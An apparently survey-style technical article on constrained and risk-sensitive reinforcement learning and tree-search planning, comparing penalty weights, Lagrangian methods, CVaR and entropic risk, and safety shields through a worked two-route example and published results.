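Return(π) − λ max(Cost(π) − d, 0)

In the two-route example, the agent incurs no penalty until p reaches 0.5, so it gains by taking Route B more often up to that point. Beyond it, raising p adds 6 to the return and 0.2λ to the penalty per unit of p, so the return minus the penalty falls if λ is above 30. Any such weight makes the even split the single best policy, so the designer only has to choose a weight above 30 instead of finding one exact value.

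The same holds for any constrained problem with strong duality, meaning that the constrained optimum minimizes the Lagrangian. The weight must exceed the Lagrange multiplier. Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties on violations from their criticism, so the two sides disagree less here than they might seem to.

However, Belouadah and colleagues object that smooth penalties, such as the square of the excess, typically match the constrained problem exactly only as the weight grows without bound. Some penalties with a kink at the limit, like the one above, can match it at a finite weight, but only under further conditions. In the example with two routes, if the penalty is β times the squared excess, the first small step over the limit adds almost no penalty, so the agent always takes it. For large enough β, the excess is 15/β. A weight of 1,500 leaves a failure rate of 11%, and a weight of 15,000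 still leaves 10.1%.

A small excess over the limit may be acceptable, and recent results for both shapes of penalty guarantee only that the excess is small. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025) uses the kinked penalty to train language models. It proves that if λ is at least R_max/ε, where R_max bounds the size of the reward, the best policy under the penalty gets at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit and exceeds the limit by at most ε. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so another policy can beat it only if its extra reward is greater than λ times its excess. With rewards between 0 and R_max, that extra reward is at most R_max, so the excess is at most R_max/λ. If rewards can be as low as −R_max, which the theorem also allows, the extra reward can be twice as large, and λ would have to double to give the same bound.

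The guarantee is also much looser than necessary for the two routes. It requires a weight of 1,000 to keep the excess within 0.01, but any weight above 30 removes it entirely. In practice, Pandit and colleagues use a moderate fixed weight and don't calculate one from the bound.

*Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (Wolf, Fatkhullin and He, 2026) proves that a squared penalty with a weight on the order of 1/ε brings both the objective and the excess to within ε of their targets, under strong duality and some technical conditions. This agrees with the 15/β in the example. The guarantee covers the final policy of training, whereas guarantees for Lagrangian methods often cover only an average over many policies. A guarantee for the final policy is more useful because averaging neural network parameters does not generally produce a policy with the average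 behaviour.

Wolf and colleagues trained agents to explore as evenly as possible in a grid world with a safety limit. Of the policies from the last 1,000 epochs of training, 97% exceeded the limit by no more than 0.1, compared with 65% for a method with an adjustable multiplier. Too large a weight mainly slowed learning. Raising it from 0.005 to 100 lengthened training from about 2,200 epochs to 10,000. These results may not carry over to agents that pursue a task reward.

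The tree search described earlier can't use the penalty on excess harm directly, because that penalty depends on the average harm of the whole policy, while the search backs up the results of single runs. Each run on the two routes has a harm of either 0 or 1, so penalizing each run for its own excess over 0.1 means subtracting 0.9λ per failure. This is an ordinary penalty again, and the agent switches from Route B to Route A at λ = 33.3. To enforce a limit on average harm, a search has to track return and harm separately.

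### Searching with an adjustable weight

Lee and colleagues introduced such a search in 2018, in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs*. In a POMDP, or partially observable MDP, the agent gets only incomplete or noisy observations of the state, so each node of the tree stands for a history of actions and observations. Their algorithm is called cost-constrained partially observable Monte Carlo planning (CC-POMCP).

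CC-POMCP's search tree stores an average return, an average cost and a visit count for every action at every node. According to *Addressing Myopic Constrained POMDP Planning with Recursive Dual Ascent* (2024), the search selects the action with the highest value of average return minus λ times average cost, plus UCT's exploration bonus. It then simulates and backs up the return and the cost as usual. Between simulations, it compares the estimated cost at the root to the limit and adjusts λ. CC-POMCP in effect runs the Lagrangian method inside a single decision, and *C-MCTS* (2023) notes that λ changes at every round of the search.

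The weakness of this design is that it relies on a single number, λ, to guide the whole tree search. The simulations explore overly risky policies if λ is too low and overly cautious ones if it is too high, so in both cases the search collects little information about the policies it needs to compare. Kurečka and colleagues found that λ often converged slowly, which left the agent safe but overcautious. An agent that must act within a fraction of a second doesn't have time for λ to converge.

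### Solving for the mixture after the search

RAMCP, which Chatterjee and colleagues also introduced in 2018, needs no such weight. It first runs an ordinary UCT search for return, ignoring cost. Then it treats the finished tree as a small model of the world and solves a linear program over it. A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables subject to limits on other weighted sums of them, and standard software solves it quickly. The original version limited the chance that the return would fall below a set value, but the method also works for expected cost.

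The variables are the probabilities that a run passes through each branch of the tree. For the two routes there are two, x_A and x_B, and the program is to

maximise 4x_A + 10x_B subject to x_A + x_B = 1 and 0.2x_B ≤ 0.1

with neither variable below zero. The solution is x_A = x_B = 0.5, and the agent draws its action with those probabilities. In a deeper tree, the probability of each node must equal the sum of the probabilities of the actions taken from it, and chance splits the probability of an action among its outcomes.

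The program can only use what the search has found. A search guided only by return concentrates its simulations on high-return branches and may barely visit a low-risk detour with almost the same return. The agent then plans with poor estimates for the actions it most needs to know about. Kurečka and colleagues saw this effect in grid worlds where rewards and costs were largely unrelated.

A successor called RAlph adds learned predictions, as AlphaZero does. *Reinforcement Learning of Risk-Constrained Policies in Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2020) defines risk as the probability that the agent ever reaches a failure state, such as the destruction of a robot. For each state, RAlph's predictor outputs the expected return, the risk and a probability for each action. The predicted return and risk replace random playouts at the leaves of the tree, and the action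 probabilities guide the search. The linear program then maximises the predicted return while keeping the predicted risk, averaged over the leaves, within the limit.

One of the paper's examples has a single decision and a risk limit of 0.6. Action a gives a reward of 1 and leads with equal probability to a failure or back to the start, where the predicted remaining risk is 0.4. Its total risk is therefore 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Action b gives no reward and leads to a state with a predicted risk of 0.1. Always choosing a would exceed the limit, so the program chooses a with probability 5/6 and b with probability 1/6, which brings the risk to exactly 0.6. During training, RAlph also varies these probabilities to explore, but only while keeping the estimated risk within the limit.

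The selection rule inside the tree still compares actions by their return, so any guidance towards safer branches has to come from the learned action probabilities. Brázdil and colleagues concede that relying on a predictor means giving up formal guarantees. But RAlph handled problems with about 6.5 million states, while the largest problem in an earlier study of a method with guarantees had 752.

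### Keeping the whole trade-off curve

Threshold UCT (T-UCT) takes the limit into account throughout the search. At every node, it stores a curve called the Pareto frontier, which gives the highest return the agent could expect from there at each level of expected cost. These curves replace the single weight for the whole tree. Each curve consists of straight segments, so the algorithm only has to store the corners.

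Route A is the corner at (0, 4) and Route B is the corner at (0.2, 10), with cost first and return second. The line between them represents every mixture of the two routes, and its slope, 30, is the Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm discards Route C, at (0.1, 6), because it lies below the line: an even mixture of A and B has a return of 7 at the same cost.

The backup builds these curves from the leaves upwards. A new node starts with one point from a simulated run and another at (0, 0), so the algorithm assumes a harmless continuation is possible until the search shows otherwise. The algorithm computes an action's curve by adding the immediate cost and reward to the curves of its possible outcomes and averaging them by probability. It computes a node's curve by pooling the corners of all its actions' curves and discarding those that a mixture of others can match or beat.

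The agent then chooses its action by comparing the corners to the limit. If every corner is above the limit, it takes the action with the lowest expected cost. If every corner is within the limit, it takes the one with the highest return. Otherwise it finds the nearest corner on each side, with costs c_low and c_high, and takes the action behind the costlier one with probability

(d − c_low) / (c_high − c_low)

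For the two routes, this is (0.1 − 0) / (0.2 − 0) = 0.5, so the agent's expected harm exactly equals the limit. The search uses the same rule to choose actions in its simulations, but gives rarely tried actions a bonus that raises their estimated return and lowers their estimated harm.

### Updating the limit after each move

An agent that replans at every step can't keep using the original limit. It has to subtract any harm it has already caused and also account for risks it took that didn't lead to harm. For example, a gamble with a 50% chance of causing 1 unit of harm uses up 0.5 of the limit even if no harm occurs.

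CC-POMCP omits this second adjustment. After a single chosen action, it subtracts the expected immediate cost and corrects for discounting, but it doesn't account for which outcome occurred. Kurečka and colleagues construct a small problem with a limit of 0.5, in which the first action leads with equal probability to a good state or a bad one. The agent always incurs a cost of 1 in the bad state, while in the good state it can gain reward by incurring cost. The bad state alone contributes 0.5 to the expected cost, so the agent should take no risk in the good state. But CC-POMCP keeps the limit at 0.5 in both states, so the agent incurs a cost of 0.5 in the good state. Its total expected cost is then 0.75, which is 50% above the limit.

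T-UCT divides the limit according to the curves. In this problem it would assign a limit of 1 to the bad state and 0 to the good one, which average to 0.5. It treats its own random choices in the same way. After drawing Route B from the even mixture, the agent has a limit of 0.2 for that run, and after drawing Route A it has a limit of 0. If the limit exceeds every estimated cost, T-UCT shares the surplus among the possible outcomes, in case the estimates are too low.

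The soundness proof requires the rule to meet two conditions. First, the immediate cost plus the discounted new limit never exceeds the old limit on average, according to the current estimates. Second, if the agent could keep to the old limit, it can also keep to the new one in whichever state it reaches. CC-POMCP breaks the second condition in the small problem, because no policy can keep to 0.5 in the bad state. RAMCP sometimes breaks the first. Kurečka and colleagues observed RAMCP's limit growing out of control in a simulated driving task where costs were easy to underestimate, after which the agent in effect ignored the constraint.

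T-UCT's soundness theorem covers problems with a finite number of states and steps. If some policy meets the limit d, then for any margin ε above zero, some finite number of search rounds per move is enough to keep T-UCT's expected cost at or below d + ε. The exploration bonus ensures that the search keeps visiting every possible history, so its estimates of the transition probabilities approach the true ones. Once the estimates are close enough, the two properties keep the expected cost within the margin.

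The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about return, and an agent that always chose the safest action would satisfy it. It also doesn't give the number of rounds needed, which matters because maintaining whole curves makes every round slower. On large grid maps, T-UCT completed about 1,000 rounds per move in the time CC-POMCP took to complete 2,600.

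## The case for controlling the worst outcomes, not the average

A limit on expected harm allows very bad runs as long as they are rare enough. In the two-route example, the agent that takes each route half the time fails in 10% of its runs, which exactly meets the limit of 0.1. But the worst 10% of those runs are all failures. A penalty has the same weakness, because the penalised return is also an average over all runs.

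Averages leave out more when harms differ in size. Suppose one robot scratches a wall on every run, at a cost of 0.1. Another does no harm in 99 of 100 runs but causes a cost of 10 in the other. Both have an expected cost of 0.1, so a penalty or an expected-cost limit treats them alike. Supporters of risk-sensitive planning want the second robot to count as more dangerous, so they replace the average with a measure that gives bad runs more weight.

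### Averaging only the worst runs

The most common such measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over a chosen worst fraction of runs. If the designer chooses the worst 10%, CVaR is the average cost of the tenth of runs with the highest costs. The wall-scratching robot has a CVaR of 0.1. The other robot has a CVaR of 1, because one in ten of the runs in its worst tenth has a cost of 10 and the rest have a cost of zero. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) notes that banking regulations already rely on measures of this kind.

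The half-and-half policy also has a CVaR of 1, since its worst tenth consists of failures. Limiting CVaR to 0.1 would let the agent fail in only one run in 100. It could then take Route B in only 5% of runs, and its average return would fall from 7 to 4.3. An expected-cost limit of 0.01 would have the same effect. When all failures have the same cost, a CVaR limit below that cost is equivalent to a stricter limit on average cost. It adds something new only when some failures are worse than others, as with the two robots.

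An agent can also maximise CVaR instead of the average return. With a penalty of λ = 20 per failure, Route B has a higher average penalised return than Route A (6 versus 4). But the worst 10% of runs on Route B each return −10, so an agent that maximises the average of its worst 10% of runs chooses Route A. This agent rejects Route B at any λ above 6, compared with 30 for an agent that maximises the average over all runs.

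### Giving large costs exponential weight

The entropic risk measure takes every run into account but weights costly ones more heavily. For a total cost Z, it is

ERM(Z) = (1/β) ln E[exp(βZ)]

where E is the average over runs and β, the risk parameter, is a positive number that the designer sets. The formula turns each run's cost into an exponential, averages the exponentials and converts the result back with a logarithm. As β approaches 0, it gives the ordinary average, and as β grows without limit, it gives the worst possible outcome, as *Recursive Entropic Risk Optimization in Discounted MDPs* (2025) explains. Route B's expected cost is 0.2. Its entropic risk is 0.21 at β = 0.1, 0.30 at β = 1 and 0.84 at β = 10.

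The same formula can adjust the penalised return if the designer treats returns as negative costs. With λ = 20 and β = 0.1, Route B is worth 1.8 instead of 6. Route A's outcome is certain, so its value stays at 4 and the agent chooses Route A.

The meaning of β depends on the scale of the reward, a problem it shares with penalty weights. Doubling every reward and penalty has the same effect on the agent's choices as doubling β. "The worst 10% of runs", by contrast, means the same on any scale. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) points out that designers usually normalise rewards, which reduces the problem.

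### Why a tree can't simply average tails

Ordinary tree search stores one average per action because averages are easy to combine. A node's average is the weighted average of its children's averages. But an average doesn't show how bad the worst outcomes are. *Beyond Expected Values* (Trinh, Nguyen et al., 2026) compares an action that always returns 5 with one that returns 10 or 0 with equal probability. Both average 5, but over the worst half of runs the first returns 5 and the second returns 0.

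Storing each child's CVaR doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose a car must pass two crossings, with an independent 10% chance of a collision at each, and each collision counts as 1. The car has two collisions in 1% of runs and exactly one in 18%. The worst tenth of runs is the 1% with two collisions plus another 9% with one, so the CVaR is 1.1. Working backwards through the tree gives a CVaR of 1 at the second crossing, and adding another 1 for the first gives 2. That is the average over the worst 1% of runs, because the calculation takes the worst tenth of the worst tenth.

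Researchers call this step-by-step quantity nested or iterated CVaR. It is a legitimate objective, but it becomes more cautious with every random step, so a designer who asks to control the worst 10% of outcomes gets a much stricter objective than intended.

To optimise the CVaR of the whole run, the agent generally has to remember the reward it has collected so far, since the best action can depend on it. Hau and colleagues confirm that including this total in the state gives correct answers. But it also adds a continuous variable, which *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* describes as too computationally demanding for all but very simple MDPs.

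A popular shortcut, which Chow and colleagues proposed in 2015, tracks the remaining tail fraction instead of the reward. Hau and colleagues showed that it can fail, using an example in which the agent's score is the average over its worst half of runs. In half of all runs, the agent receives 10. In the others, it can accept a gamble that pays 100 with probability 0.6 and loses 50 with probability 0.4, or decline and receive 0. If it declines, its worst half of runs all earn 0. If it gambles, 20% of all runs lose 50, and runs that earn 10 fill the rest of the worst half, for a CVaR of (0.2 × −50 + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. The best achievable value is therefore 0, but the shortcut computes 4. More precise calculation doesn't remove this error, because the shortcut allows a different action for each way of dividing the tail between the two situations, whereas a real agent has to commit to one.

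Entropic risk avoids all this because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials. At β = 1, each of the two crossings has an entropic risk of 0.159. The risk of the whole run is 0.317, whether the designer calculates it from complete runs or adds up the crossings. In general, the lowest achievable risk from state s at step h is

V(s, h) = minₐ ERM(c + γV(s′, h + 1))

where c is the immediate cost of action a, s′ is the next state, and the formula uses βγʰ as its risk parameter. With discounting, the measure therefore treats later costs more like ordinary averages. *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures* cites proofs that no other risk measure has a recursion of this kind.

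### Trees that keep a record of outcomes

Trinh and colleagues bring CVaR into the tree with two algorithms, CATSO and PATSO, which store a distribution of sampled returns for every action instead of only an average. CATSO sorts the samples into a grid of values, while PATSO stores the values themselves and merges the closest pair when it runs out of space. Each node calculates CVaR from these records but passes a single number up the tree, so the algorithms optimise the nested version of CVaR. Their error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n after n simulations, apart from errors caused by the grid or the merging.

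In a maze with a guarded shortcut, ordinary UCT incurred a severe penalty in about 62 of 200 test runs, CATSO in about one and PATSO in none. The gains were less consistent in a road network, where PATSO never incurred the largest costs but CATSO incurred them slightly more often than UCT.

*Online Risk-Averse Planning in POMDPs Using Iterated CVaR Value Function* (Pariente and Indelman, 2026) adapts two planners for agents with incomplete observations. A new sample can change which outcomes belong to the tail, so the search recalculates CVaR from all of an action's recorded outcomes after each simulation. The paper also replaces UCT's exploration bonus, which is justified by a bound on the error of an average. With four seconds of planning per step, the new planners reduced nested CVaR at the worst 10% by 17% to 51% in two tasks.

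The error bound is far too loose to support these results. Pariente and Indelman proved it for a simpler, exhaustive search, and it contains a factor that grows as the tree gets deeper and the tail gets smaller. At a depth of ten steps, the factor is 55 for an ordinary average and about 1.2 billion for the worst 10%.

### CVaR-MCTS

Zhang, Ghosh and Lan (2025), in *Tail-Risk-Safe Monte Carlo Tree Search under PAC-Level Guarantees*, use CVaR as a limit instead of an objective. Their algorithm, CVaR-MCTS, tries to maximise average return while keeping the CVaR of total cost within a limit. At each node, it selects the action with the highest value of

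Q + b − λ(CVaR + b′ − B)

where Q is the action's average return, CVaR its estimated tail cost and B the remaining cost budget. The term b is an exploration bonus like UCT's, and b′ is a similar term that makes unfamiliar actions look riskier. Each node adjusts its own Lagrange multiplier λ.

The safety guarantee is of the PAC type, short for "probably approximately correct". It assumes that each step costs between 0 and 1 and that the estimated CVaR is already within the limit. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true CVaR then exceeds the limit by no more than ε, provided that the search has visited every internal node at least

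4 ln(2K/δ) / ((1 − α)²ε²)

times. K is the number of separate costs, and 1 − α is the tail fraction, so α = 0.9 means the worst 10%. With one cost, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 148,000 visits to every internal node, while a typical search has 1,000 to 10,000 rounds in total. For the worst 1%, it requires 14.8 million.

Even these numbers may be too low. The proof uses each run's average cost per step, although the limit applies to total cost. For a run of 20 steps, the same argument applied to the total would require 400 times as many samples. The proof also sets the number of samples equal to the number of steps in a run, which the theorem doesn't. And it relies on a bound for independent samples, although a search's later choices depend on earlier results. *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* reports that Shah and colleagues raised the same objection about independence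 against the original analysis of UCT.

A second theorem bounds the search's regret, the return it loses compared with the best policy within the limit. Over T simulations, the total regret is at most a constant times √(T ln T), so the average regret per simulation approaches zero as T grows.

Zhang and colleagues first tested the algorithm on a grid with hazardous cells. CVaR-MCTS brought the average cost of the worst 10% of runs below the limit within 2,000 episodes, and ordinary MCTS never did. They then tested it on four simulated driving tasks. On the highway, CVaR-MCTS had an average reward of 0.76 and a CVaR of 0.30, compared with 0.41 and 0.70 for ordinary MCTS. The other three tasks gave similar results.

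The driving results are hard to interpret. The limit was 0.2 per step, or 4 over a run of 20 steps. If the published CVaR figures are averages per step, every method exceeded the limit, and if they are totals, even ordinary MCTS was well within it. Oddly, a search for reward alone also got little more than half the reward of a search with a safety limit. The ordinary search evidently missed better policies it could have chosen, so the comparison is weak evidence that controlling the tail does not reduce reward.

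### Entropic risk in the tree

*Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* minimises the entropic risk of a single total cost, which can include a penalty for danger, and sets no separate cost limit. For each action at a node, the search records the total costs that followed in earlier simulations. It calculates the action's entropic risk from these costs, subtracts an exploration bonus and selects the action with the lowest result. The bonus is proportional to √(√N/n) instead of UCT's √(ln N/n), where N is the number of visits to the node and n is the number of times the action was used. This bonus shrinks more slowly than UCT's, which makes the convergence proof possible.

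Under the main theorem, the estimate at the root converges to the lowest achievable entropic risk in problems with a finite number of steps and bounded costs. The error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of simulations. The paper also proves "polynomial regret concentration", which means that the probability of a large error falls as a power of its size. This is much slower than the exponential fall in many standard sampling bounds.

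Greater caution slows the convergence. For a single decision with costs between −R and R, the error bound includes the factor exp(2βR). At R = 1, this is about 7 for β = 1 and about 5 × 10²¹ for β = 25.

The search nevertheless worked at β = 25 in the paper's largest experiment, in which a simulated robot packs groceries. In 500 episodes with 5,000 simulations per search, crushed items and spills fell from 40 at β = 1 to 7 at β = 25. In two problems small enough to solve exactly, the search also came close to the best possible risk in 18 of 19 settings. But in the grocery experiment, a rival search that tracks the accumulated cost, adapted from earlier work by Hayes and colleagues, did about as well, reducing the total from 40 to 5. The experiments therefore support the risk measure more than this particular search method.

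### Fewer useful samples and lower returns

An estimate of the worst 1% from 1,000 simulations depends on only ten runs. Methods that focus on the tail therefore need many more simulations than ordinary search for the same precision, and the number grows as the events of concern become rarer.

Methods that control the worst outcomes also give up average return. In one of Trinh and colleagues' tasks, the agent can take a guaranteed reward of 2 or a gamble that yields 500 with probability 0.4 and loses 10 otherwise. The gamble averages 194. CATSO and PATSO, set to focus on the worst 25% of runs, took the 2, while UCT gambled and lost in about 60% of runs. Few designers would give up 192 points on average to avoid losing 10, so choosing the tail fraction takes as much care as choosing a penalty weight.

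### Guarantees that depend on the simulator

The guarantees for CATSO, PATSO, CVaR-MCTS and the entropic search all assume that simulated outcomes have the same probabilities as real ones. Simulator errors can also matter more for a tail than for an average. If a crash costs 1 and happens in 1% of real runs but only 0.1% of simulated ones, the simulator underestimates the expected cost by 0.009 and the CVaR of the worst 10% by 0.09.

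Zhang and colleagues address this with a variant, W-MCTS, which adds a safety margin to the estimated CVaR. The margin is ε₀/((1 − α)√N), where N is the number of visits to the state and ε₀ is the initial error of the model. W-MCTS did better than CVaR-MCTS in all four driving tasks, with a reward of 0.84 and a CVaR of 0.24 on the highway. But the margin shrinks with every visit, which makes sense only if the model becomes more accurate during the search. If a fixed simulator gives the wrong probability for a crash, more simulations reduce the margin without correcting the error. Even a correct simulator doesn't help if the search never samples the rare disaster.

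## The case for blocking unsafe actions before the search considers them

A penalty lowers the value of a harmful action, but a large enough reward can always outweigh it. Supporters of exclusion think some actions should be unavailable however large the reward, so they remove those actions first and let the agent maximise its return over the rest. In the two-route example, a rule that blocks any action with a failure probability above 0.1 leaves only Route A, for a return of 4. The agent would still take Route A if Route B's return were 10,000. With a penalty, the designer would have to raise λ from just over 30 to just over 49,980 to get the same result.

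Where a single failure is unacceptable, *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) requires the probability of failure to be exactly zero. Its rule doesn't depend on the reward, so the designer can work it out once and reuse it for many tasks.

### Computing a shield

A shield removes unsafe actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) describes two places to put one. A pre-shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-shield lets the agent propose any action and replaces the unsafe ones. This replacement can interfere with learning unless the designer credits each reward to the action the agent actually took.

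The main example is a delivery drone that flies over a grid with buildings, where the wind can push it diagonally. The designer supplies a model of how the drone moves and marks the building cells as unsafe. For an absolute guarantee of safety, the calculation ignores the wind's probabilities and assumes the worst possible wind at every step.

The calculation starts from the set of unsafe cells and works backwards. On each pass, it adds every cell where, whatever the drone does, the wind could push it into the set. For example, if the drone can only fly north or east, an empty cell just west of a building joins the set, because a gust could turn either move into a crash. The calculation stops when a pass adds nothing. The cells still outside the set form the "winning region", and the shield allows every action that is certain to keep the drone inside it.

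The shield covers every transition in the model, so it accounts for a rare disaster even if no simulation samples it. A drone that starts in the winning region never reaches an unsafe cell, whatever its policy proposes, even during training. In one demonstration, the model included a second drone that tried to cause a collision. The shielded agent never crashed, and it learned to deliver packages in a fraction of the time an unshielded agent took because it didn't have to learn to avoid the other drone.

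### Shields that allow a small risk

Absolute safety is often out of reach. If a sensor can fail at any moment, a worst-case opponent always makes it fail, and no action may count as safe. A probabilistic shield instead uses β(s), the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state that any policy can achieve from state s:

β(s) = minₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) β(s′)

where β is 1 for unsafe states and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program can start with β = 0 for all other states and apply the formula repeatedly until the numbers settle. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that these estimates approach the true values from below. A shield needs an upper bound, so they use a variant of the method that provides one.

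Könighofer and colleagues count an action as safe if the agent, after taking it, can still keep the probability of disaster within the next h steps at or below ε. They limit the number of steps because a disaster that has a small chance of happening at every step will almost certainly happen eventually.

In the second demonstration, the wind had a 5% chance of displacing the drone, and the shields looked 20 steps ahead. With ε = 0, which allowed no risk, the drone took a long detour around a building. With ε = 0.03 or 0.05, it flew between the buildings but kept slightly further from the walls than an unshielded drone. The agents with these two shields learned faster and earned more reward than both the unshielded agent and the agent with ε = 0.

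Because this rule checks each step separately, it can let the total risk exceed ε. Suppose ε is 0.1 and the agent takes four steps, each with a choice between a safe action and one that fails with probability 0.1. The risky action passes the check every time, because the agent could still choose safe actions from then on. An agent that takes it at all four steps fails with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

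Hamel-De le Court and colleagues fix this by adding a "safety level" to the state, the probability of disaster the agent is still allowed. With each action, the agent divides its level among the possible next states. The probability-weighted average of the new levels can't exceed the old level, and no state can receive less than its β. In the four-step example, the first risky action uses up the whole level of 0.1, since failure has a level of 1 and a probability of 0.1. If the agent survives, its level is 0 and it can't take any more risks. T-UCT divides its cost limit in much the same way.

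The agent may also randomise under this rule. With a level of 0.1, it could split its runs evenly between the two routes, as it could under a limit on expected harm. Here, though, even an untrained agent can't exceed the limit.

In tests on small grid worlds, a media-streaming task and a version of Pac-Man, the shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training and earned more reward than two standard methods for constrained problems. In a task where the shortest route led through lava, it learned much more slowly than an unshielded agent because it had to find a longer route.

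### Learning behind a shield

Oh and colleagues proved that a shield doesn't have to limit how well an agent can learn to perform its task, contrary to what many researchers assume. Their proof assumes a perfect shield, which replaces every action that would take the agent out of the largest possible safe region and leaves all other actions alone. Any policy becomes safe once the shield has corrected it, and every safe policy passes through unchanged. The best policy with the shield is therefore the best safe policy. It may still earn much less than an unsafe one, as in the two-route example, where its return is 4 instead of 10.

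One study tested two approximate filters on a simulated car that had to reach a goal among pillars or drive fast in circles inside a walled square. The first filter simulated each proposed action followed by a learned fallback policy, and accepted the action only if the car could then stop safely. It allowed no safety violations in five training runs on each task, and the final returns matched or exceeded those of methods without a filter. The second filter used a learned estimate of safety instead of simulation. It allowed some violations, but fewer than the methods without a filter.

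### Shielding the whole search tree

In a tree search, a shield can check either the agent's next action alone or every action in the simulated futures. Sheng, Parker and Feng (2023) compared the two for agents with incomplete observations in *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding*. Their shield checks all the states the agent might be in and blocks an action unless the agent can still be certain of reaching its goal and avoiding unsafe states.

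In one test, a robot had to cross a 9-by-9 grid without hitting an obstacle or running out of battery, and noisy sensors reported its position and charge. Without a shield, it had an average return of 742 and 40 unsafe visits per run. Two kinds of shield each reduced the unsafe visits to zero. The average return fell to −262 with the shield that checked only the next action, but rose to 905 with the one that checked the whole search tree.

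If the shield checks only the next action, the simulations still follow routes that the shield will later block. The search overvalues those routes, so the robot sets off on routes it can't finish. Checking the whole tree removes the unsafe simulations before they can affect the estimates. It also made the search faster in this test, taking 0.81 seconds per step, compared with 1.19 without a shield.

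### C-MCTS: pruning with a learned critic

Exact shields can take too long to compute. In three of the nine problems that Sheng and colleagues tried, the calculation for the whole model didn't finish within an hour. They avoided this by splitting the model into parts, which can make the shield stricter than necessary. *C-MCTS*, short for "constrained Monte Carlo tree search", replaces the exact calculation with a safety critic, a learned predictor of an action's future cost. This method requires a slow, accurate simulator for training the critic and a fast, rough one for the search.

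To gather training data, the agent plans with MCTS in the accurate simulator under a penalised reward. After each round, the program adjusts λ, as Lagrangian methods do, and keeps the runs from every value. These runs range from reckless to cautious, so the data probably include states where the next action determines whether the agent stays within its limit.

The critic learns from these runs by temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the immediate cost plus the critic's own discounted prediction for the next step. These targets vary less than the total costs of whole runs. C-MCTS trains an ensemble of several networks and averages their predictions. The predictions tend to differ in situations unlike the training data, so C-MCTS uses their standard deviation, σ, to measure uncertainty. If the agent exceeds the cost limit when tested in the accurate simulator,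 the program collects more data and trains the critic again.

The deployed agent has no penalty weight. Its search selects actions by reward alone, but before adding a new action to the tree, it checks the expected total cost. It prunes the action if

C_path + γᵗQ_c > d

where C_path is the discounted cost along the path from the root, t the number of steps on that path, Q_c the critic's average prediction and d the limit. Suppose d is 1, γ is 0.95 and the path has had a cost of 1 at its second step, which counts as 0.95. Three steps from the root, an action with a predicted cost of 0.1 brings the total to 1.04, so the search prunes it. An action with a predicted cost of 0.05 brings it to 0.99 and stays.

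If the prediction's uncertainty, σ, is above a set maximum, the search ignores the prediction and keeps the action. Uncertainty therefore makes the agent less cautious. In one experiment, the search discarded most of the predictions when the maximum was 0.1, and the agent exceeded its cost limit. It stayed within the limit when the maximum was 0.5.

In the two-route example, an accurate critic would predict a cost of 0.2 for Route B. With a limit of 0.1, C-MCTS would prune that route and always take Route A, even though a limit on average cost allows taking each route half the time.

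### How C-MCTS performed

The main test was Rocksample, in which a rover crosses a grid and collects rocks. The rover earns a reward of 10 for each good rock it collects and for leaving the grid on the right, and loses 10 for each bad rock. It can check rocks with a sensor that is less accurate at a distance. Each check has a cost of 1, and the discounted total cost must not exceed 1 on average.

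The baselines were CC-POMCP, which adjusts its penalty weight during the search, and plain MCTS with the best fixed weight. Over 100 episodes on each of three grids, C-MCTS kept its average cost just below the limit and had the fewest episodes above it. Plain MCTS earned about as much on most grids but exceeded the limit more often. CC-POMCP was overcautious and earned less, even with about 1,000 times as many search rounds:

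| Rocksample grid | C-MCTS reward (1,024 rounds) | CC-POMCP reward (about 1 million rounds) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 5, 7 rocks | 13.93 | 13.72 |
| 7 × 7, 8 rocks | 11.00 | 9.83 |
| 11 × 11, 11 rocks | 7.14 | 5.26 |

These figures show that C-MCTS needs fewer rounds, but not that it needs less computing overall, because they leave out the work of training the critic and the time the critic adds to each round.

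With the same number of rounds, C-MCTS also built deeper trees than the baselines, because pruning left it fewer branches to explore. But a deeper tree doesn't reliably indicate better planning. On the largest grid, CC-POMCP also searched deeply but earned little reward, probably because its penalty weight got stuck at a poor value.

In another test, the search used an inaccurate planning model. The agent had to reach the top right corner of an 8-by-8 grid without entering unsafe squares. Wind in eight squares at the top pushed it down one square with probability 0.3. The planning model had no wind, while the simulator used to train the critic had wind with probability 0.25. C-MCTS kept to the two right-hand columns and never entered an unsafe square. CC-POMCP sometimes went along the top, where the wind blew it into unsafe squares. The test shows that a critic can make up for a poor planning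 model. It is weaker evidence for pruning itself, because CC-POMCP didn't have the better simulator.

### ConstrainedZero: a threshold that adapts

*ConstrainedZero* extends BetaZero, a version of AlphaZero for agents with incomplete observations. It adds a network output that estimates the probability that the run will fail, and trains this output on whether past runs failed.

For each action in the tree, the search combines p, the probability of failing now, with p′, the probability of failing later:

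p + δ(1 − p)p′

where δ discounts later failures. If δ is 1, a 2% risk now and a 5% risk later make 6.9%. The search averages these results over its simulations. It then applies a selection rule like AlphaZero's, but only to actions whose failure probability is within a threshold.

A fixed threshold could rule out every action, so each node has its own adjustable threshold, which starts at the designer's target Δ₀. If the action just tried is riskier than the threshold, the threshold rises by η(1 − Δ₀), where η is a step size. Otherwise it falls by ηΔ₀. With a target of 1%, one risky action raises the threshold as much as 99 safe ones lower it. The threshold can't fall below the lowest failure probability at the node, so at least one action always qualifies. The search uses the higher of this threshold and the original target, so adapting the threshold can only loosen the rule.

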